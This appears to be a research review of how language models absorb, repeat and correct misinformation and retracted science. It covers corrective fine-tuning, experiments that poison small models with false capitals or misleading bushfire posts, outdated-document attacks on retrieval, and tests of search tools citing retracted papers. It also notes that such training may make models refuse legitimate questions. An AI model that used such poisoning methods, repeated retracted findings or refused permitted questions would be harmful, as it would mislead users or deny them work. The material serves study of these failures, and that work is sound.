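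After fine-tuning, four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters rejected an average of 76.0% of new false claims, up from 45.8%, and their average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Their general knowledge scores barely changed. Raising the share of false claims to 20% increased one model's rejections from 79.0% to 85.0%, but lowered its general knowledge score by 2.7 points.

The training carried over only partly to other subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims.

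The tests behind these rejection rates contained only false claims, so a model could have scored 100% by rejecting everything. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that too much of this training might make a model refuse legitimate questions, and leave that problem for later work. They compared the trained models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned only on the true answers, so some of the improvement may have come from fine-tuning in general.

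Proponents of corrective training data hope that models will learn to recognise the style of misinformation, such as emotional language and invented citations. That would help little with a retracted paper written like any other paper. For retractions, the main value of corrective data is probably in teaching specific corrections, which somebody would have to write.

### Right answers, wrong decisions

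Corrective training can restore a fact without restoring the model's ability to use it. Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using the card game on which all eight of their models had become less accurate after training on false information.

The game uses eight cities, one of which is the capital of a given country, such as France. The model is never shown all eight at once. It answers seven questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. Each city has its own pattern of right answers, and a fixed rule picks the city whose pattern best fits the model's answers. The patterns differ enough that the rule still picks the right city if one answer is wrong. Suppose the model has learned that the capital of France is Berlin. The patterns for Berlin and Paris differ on four of the seven questions and match on the other three.

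In the correction experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on data in which they had replaced every true statement about the capitals of 11 countries with a false one. They then trained it on the true statements, and did the same with a clean model that had never seen the false ones. They ran the experiment three times with different countries.

After correction, the misled models preferred the true capital to the false one in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But they picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. The clean models picked it in 88.4%.

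After the correction, the misled models were bad at the questions in general. On questions where the true and false capitals called for the same answer, they were right 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the clean models. They chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so the errors did not come from retaining them. Before the correction, the misled models' accuracy in the game had been between 81.1% and 93.5%, so the damage appeared when the researchers reversed what the models had learned. The cause is unclear.

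This result comes from one small model and one kind of fact. Tian and Rizoiu began with nine combinations of models and facts, but six failed because the models couldn't play well enough even before training on false data. In two others, some of the clean models also did badly after further training, so there was no sound comparison.

The outcome was much better when the false statements had been added beside the true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons and picked the right card in 82.7% of games, down from 88.8% before correction. The false statements still had some influence. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for clean models that had received the same training.

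Most myths resemble this second case, because the web also contains the truth. A fraudulent trial that was the only study of a drug is closer to the first case, though a model would then have no true result to return to.

Tian and Rizoiu also continued training on text that left out the countries concerned, but this didn't make the false capitals less frequent. In the experiment that had kept the true statements, answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. A developer therefore can't count on removing a claim by filtering it from the next batch of data and continuing to train the same model.

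### The arson story

Real misinformation is usually more complicated than a wrong capital city. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and news briefs about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Across three training runs, the claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the misleading posts, compared with three after training on the corrected posts and one after training on neutral text.

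Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 people. The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out how the models had learned the story. Passages that combined the correct number, 24, with the phrase about arson arrests led to the false claim in 58.3% of answers, while passages that gave 183 but described the charges correctly never led to it.

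A developer who searched a model's answers for "183" would therefore miss more than half of the false ones. Similarly, the Supreme Court dropped the 80% reoffending figure in *Smith v. Doe* but kept the phrase "frightening and high". The result also resembles the continued influence effect, in which people tend to hold on to a causal explanation.

In a separate test, the researchers asked the models how many people police had charged and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. As training continued, the models trained on the misleading posts almost stopped answering 183, but their wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because many of them switched to 133. Training on the corrected posts produced fewer wrong results, 48, but none of the final models gave the correct number.

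### Keeping up with science

Each correction also risks disturbing what a model has learned about related research. *ScienceMeter* (2025) measures this with claims from papers in ten fields. The researchers updated models with the abstracts of new papers, either by training the models further on them, putting them in the prompt, or both. They then asked the models to judge whether a named paper supported a claim, or to write a claim that the paper supported. An answer counted as correct only if the model was also confident.

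In computer science, the best methods preserved 85.9% of the claims the models had previously got right, taught them 71.7% of the new ones, and enabled them to predict 37.7% of the claims in still later papers. No single method did best on all three measures. When the models had to write claims, they were about three times as likely to become confidently wrong as to become unsure.

These tests only added findings to a model, so they don't show how well the methods would handle a retraction. If an update can disturb one in seven neighbouring claims, a developer who corrects a retracted trial should also check the model's answers about related trials that remain sound.

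### Training again from scratch

Retraining from scratch avoids the problem of overwriting a claim the model has already learned, but it is expensive. Training is commonly estimated to take six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 8.3 million hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, one successful run would cost about $17 million, before experiments or fine-tuning. Dividing the data into shards can reduce the work, but not by much when a claim appears in many shards.

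Nobody would spend that much to remove one paper. But developers train new models anyway, and checking the data against a list of retractions would add very little to the cost. The list would be out of date almost at once, though, because journals issued nearly 19 retraction notices a day in 2025. A filter would also miss many recent papers that journals will eventually retract, since retractions usually come years after publication.

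A new model also learns from errors that remain on the web. Gracia found copies of at least 124 corrected errors in EU law in a large collection of web pages, and 113 of them were on sites the EU doesn't control. Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that buying clean text from publishers wouldn't replace the open web, because licensing deals are practical only with large rights holders and can't supply enough text.

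*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* explains that training on AI-generated text can make models worse, so some developers may want datasets collected before such text became common. Those datasets don't reflect retractions made after they were collected. A developer could still check them against a current list of retractions, which would catch the retracted papers but not the pages that repeat their findings.

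## Does looking up current sources solve the problem?

A system that searches when a user asks a question can find a retraction published that morning, without any change to the model's weights. Thelwall found that three models missed most famous retractions when they answered from memory, and concluded that models have little ability to recognise retracted studies unless they check online. But searching helps only if the system finds the retraction and mentions it. In tests, many search tools cited retracted papers without a warning.

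### Where a retraction can get lost

Suppose a journal has retracted the main trial of drug X, and a user asks whether the drug reduces fatigue. A retrieval system can lose the retraction at any of five steps:

1. The index. Before anyone asks a question, the operator builds a searchable collection of documents, usually split into passages. If the operator copied the trial's record before the retraction and never updated it, the index contains no sign of the problem.
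2. The ranking. The system turns the question and each passage into vectors, *q* and *d*, and typically scores each passage by *q*·*d* / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is highest when the two vectors point the same way. The trial's abstract is about drug X and fatigue, so it scores well. A notice saying that the editors have concerns about the data has less in common with the question and may not make the top ten.
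3. The copy. The system may fetch the paper from a preprint server or a university website, where it has no retraction label. Even in a labelled copy, the label may be in a different passage from the one the system fetches.
4. The reading. The model receives the question and the chosen passages in one prompt, and may overlook a label among thousands of other words.
5. The answer. The model may recognise the retraction and still leave it out, as models often did with errors in Chen and colleagues' routine tasks.

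In mid-2025 the librarian Aaron Tay compared how research tools handled two retracted papers from 2020, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. One was a widely criticised study of mentoring in science. The other had attracted little attention, and its journal quietly retracted it in 2021.

Ai2 Scholar QA, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, described the criticism and retraction of the mentoring study but summarised the obscure paper without a warning. Tay suspects it relied on what other articles said about the mentoring study. Undermind, another research tool, missed the mentoring study's retraction but caught the obscure paper's, because its index had "RETRACTED" in that paper's title. The records in scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant correctly labelled a retracted paper, but the tools' summaries left the label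 out. OpenAI's and Google's "deep research" modes, which search the whole web, found the obscure paper's retraction through a blog post on Retraction Watch.

Tay also uploaded a PDF of the obscure paper to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM and asked for summaries. None of the summaries included a warning that the paper was retracted, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" in large letters across the page. The tools tended to detect the stamp only if Tay asked about it.

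### Checking each document's status

An ordinary program can check for retractions before the model reads anything. Crossref, the organisation that registers most DOIs for journal articles, bought Retraction Watch's database in 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, Retraction Watch updates the list every working day. Each entry has fields for the paper's DOI, the notice's DOI, the date, the reasons and the type of notice. Crossref's online service also links each notice to the retracted paper by listing the paper's DOI in the notice's record.

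The program looks up the DOI of each retrieved document in the list. If it finds a match, it can remove the document or attach a warning and the text of the notice. Tay recommends removing retracted papers by default, but giving users who are studying the retraction itself an option to include them, clearly labelled.

This check can miss problems, as the hypothetical painkiller trials show. Four genuine trials found little or no effect, but pooling them with the fabricated trial E made the drug appear to work. Suppose the journal has retracted trial E, and a user asks whether the painkiller works.

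| Retrieved document | Reported fall in pain | DOI on the retraction list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial E | 6 points | Yes | The program removes it |
| A review that pooled all five trials | 3.25 points | No | The model reads it |
| Trial A | 1 point | No | The model reads it |

The program has correctly removed the retracted trial, but the model will probably still answer that the drug works, and cite a peer-reviewed article that no journal has retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI research tools that has the same blind spot:

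score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

An answer that cites only the review gets a perfect score of 1.

The program could also check every reference in the review, which would reveal trial E. Someone would then have to work out whether the review's conclusion depends on that trial. If the review is a meta-analysis, they can recalculate the result without it. The dependence is much harder to judge in an article that just says the drug relieves pain and cites six papers. The check would also miss articles that use a trial's results without citing it, as some did with the falsified nutrition trial.

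The list also has gaps. Some entries have no DOI, and a preprint may have a different DOI from the published paper. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that Retraction Watch's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, doesn't call the database comprehensive, because accurate records require more manual work than anyone has the resources to do. But older retractions are easy to find. In Gracia's random sample of 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier, OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, had flagged 392. A tool that cites one of these without a warning has probably not used publicly downloadable retraction data.

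### Nine tools and 15 retracted papers

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of search tools. Between June and September 2025, they tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited in Retraction Watch's ranking and five retracted shortly before the study. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. Then they asked whether the paper was retracted, and why.

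| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers cited without a warning when asked about the topic (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus are designed for research, but none of them got a complete set of answers right. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may search their own databases, which their operators don't regularly update, while general chatbots search more widely.

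A tool got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized" if it didn't mention the retraction. On the topic questions, however, a tool that never found the paper counted as correct. The last question also gave away the answer to the one before it by asking why the paper was retracted.

One of the 15 papers reported a famous trial of the Mediterranean diet. The journal retracted the paper in 2018 because of problems with how patients were assigned to diets, and the authors republished it at the same time with a new analysis and much the same conclusion. A tool that reported the finding but not the retraction would have failed the test but still given the user roughly the right answer.

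The tools' answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated each question, the rating changed for 3% of ChatGPT 4's answers and 25% of those from Consensus.

### Other tests of search tools and chatbots

Asking a chatbot to check a reference list can produce many false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the anaesthetist behind the starch trials, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers.

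At those rates, a chatbot that flagged 24 retracted papers would also flag about ten valid ones. The higher error rate for Boldt's own papers suggests that the chatbots partly judged papers by their author's reputation. The article doesn't specify which chatbots searched the web, so some of them may have answered from memory.

Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review, its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Labenbacher and colleagues, however, describe the same study as finding unacknowledged retracted papers in more than 70% of prompts, so neither figure is certain.

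MIT Technology Review then used the 21 papers to test four research tools in June 2025. Elicit cited five of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2 Scholar QA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions.

ChatGPT was still recommending retracted papers in 2026. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked it for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017. Asked about TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells, ChatGPT offered a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use, although the journal had retracted it in 2024 for falsified data. Two selected examples don't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake.

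Legal research tools can also treat overturned law as current. In a 2024 study, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that LexisNexis's AI tool did this with the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions. The Supreme Court had overruled the case behind that test in 2022, when it also overruled *Roe v. Wade*.

### What vendors have changed

Some companies have responded by screening for retracted papers. Consensus told MIT Technology Review that it had lacked good retraction data and now combines several sources, including Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated its test in August 2025, Consensus cited five of the 21 papers, down from 18. Elicit removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted. Tay reports that Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant, two tools from the big citation databases, exclude retracted papers altogether.

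Other developers had done less by then. The Allen Institute told the magazine that its tool didn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers, and Perplexity replied only that it does not claim to be 100% accurate.

The drop from 18 papers to five is large for a change that required no new model. But the magazine counted only citations to the retracted papers themselves, so its test can't show whether Consensus still repeated their findings from review articles.

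### Memory against documents

Retrieving a correction helps only if the model uses it. Studies disagree about how often models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, while in 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models followed the document about 96% of the time.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference partly to the documents the two teams used. Longpre's team swapped one name for another in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

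Jeripity Venkata also tested five recent models on 450 questions, such as who directed a film, pairing each question with a sentence that gave a wrong answer. When the sentence came with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and then saw the same sentence as a new source, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

Models were less likely to follow a contradicting sentence when the fact was well known. After giving an answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the contradicting sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular ones. A correction may therefore be less likely to work if the claim is famous or if the chatbot has already repeated it in the conversation.

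The added sentences were all false, so following them was a mistake. A model that follows supplied text this readily will usually follow a retraction notice, but it will also usually follow the retracted paper if the search returns that instead.

### Outdated documents

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often a genuine but outdated document misleads a model. It covers 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, including 87 in medicine and 100 in law. One was the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

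The researchers counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. On medical questions, one outdated document turned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct answers into wrong ones. In tests of Llama and Qwen models, outdated documents overturned 30% and 37% of correct answers when the prompt didn't tell the model to trust the document, and 66% and 75% when it did. Companies that instruct a model to answer only from retrieved sources, a common way to prevent invented answers, may be making this problem worse.

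In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question, so that the guidance in the same document was either still valid or out of date. The models rarely changed their answers enough. But when the prompt also included the date the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

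Gracia's tests on corrected EU laws support the same conclusion. Without labels, the larger models chose the second version they were shown 82% to 95% of the time. Once the corrected text had a label, they nearly always chose it.

Ranking newer documents higher is a weaker remedy. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by relevance, date and signs that they had been replaced, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. A newer official page can also be less accurate than the one it replaced, as with the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism.

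### When the record is incomplete

A status record can make a model less careful. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using Internet standards, which engineers often replace with newer versions. They asked models to check answers that cited a standard, and gave the models the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new versions. In some tests, they added a line from a record of replacements. For 24 replaced standards, they deleted the entry, so the record wrongly listed the old version as still in force.

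| Model | Replaced standards caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models could usually tell from the texts that a newer standard had replaced the old one, but they often dropped that conclusion when the record contradicted it. Changing the line in the record to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma caught most of the replacements it had missed because of the record, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid.

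A paper's retraction is usually harder to infer from the text than the replacement of an Internet standard by one with nearly the same title. Still, a tool that returns "no retraction found" after each check could lead the model to ignore a criticism or an expression of concern in the next passage. It would be safer to add a note only when the check finds a retraction, as a warning.

### Keeping what other evidence supports

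A model that accounts for a retraction also has to work out what still holds without the paper. Park and colleagues had models choose among three candidates. The models often dropped a right answer when one reason for it was removed, even though another reason still supported it.

When the answer should have stayed the same, Qwen3-14B got 17.1% of cases right and Llama 3.1 8B got 91.1%. Which kind of case was harder depended on the task. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, the models got 30.9% right when the answer should have stayed the same and 81.3% when it should have changed. On bAbI, which tests whether a model can keep track of events in short stories, they did slightly better when the answer should have stayed the same.

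Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on unchanged answers by only 3.2 percentage points on average across four tasks. Fine-tuning on the candidate task worked much better for that task, where all five models then got at least 98.8% of unchanged answers right, but it raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points on average.

*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly small effect from instructions. The researchers gave older models maths problems that the models could normally solve and added wrong equations. GPT-4o mini's accuracy dropped from 98.0% to 85.6%, and telling it to correct any errors raised it only to 88.2%. Fine-tuning it on examples that corrected the error in the first step of the solution raised accuracy to 95.7%.

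If models treat retrieved papers the same way, a retraction notice could cause a new mistake. After retrieving a notice that one trial of drug X was fraudulent, a model might generate the claim that no evidence supports the drug, even though three sound trials do.

### Repeating a claim without endorsing it

Search results increasingly include articles that models wrote from other search results. Liu (2026) simulated this in *When Generated Information Returns*, using 12 facts and four models. In each of five rounds, the models wrote short articles from a set of sources with three false accounts for every correct one. From the third round on, one group of writers also received the previous round's articles, while a comparison group received more of the original material.

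In the last round, 92 of 96 articles in the group that reused earlier articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the comparison group. But fewer endorsed it (14 compared with 22). Many articles attributed the claim to somebody or presented it as one side of a dispute. Only 18 of the 96 explicitly rejected it.

The effect of reuse was small, and one model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles. The high numbers in both groups are more striking, but Liu's set-up made them likely because most of the sources were false and the instructions asked for an article based on the supplied material rather than a fact-check.

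Liu also tried editing the false detail out of earlier articles before the next models read them. One article about a NASA briefing in Washington had reported that "Most community posts place the event in Houston". Liu replaced the city with "one location", but a model reading the edited article wrote the same sentence about Houston again, because the original posts were still among its sources. Across the 12 facts, the edits made almost no difference. With the unedited text, 35 of 48 articles in one run and 36 in the other contained the false claim without rejecting it. With the edited text, 36 did in both runs.

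A sentence like the one about Houston is hard for a search tool to flag. It accurately describes the posts, and the article that contains it would not be on a list of retracted papers.
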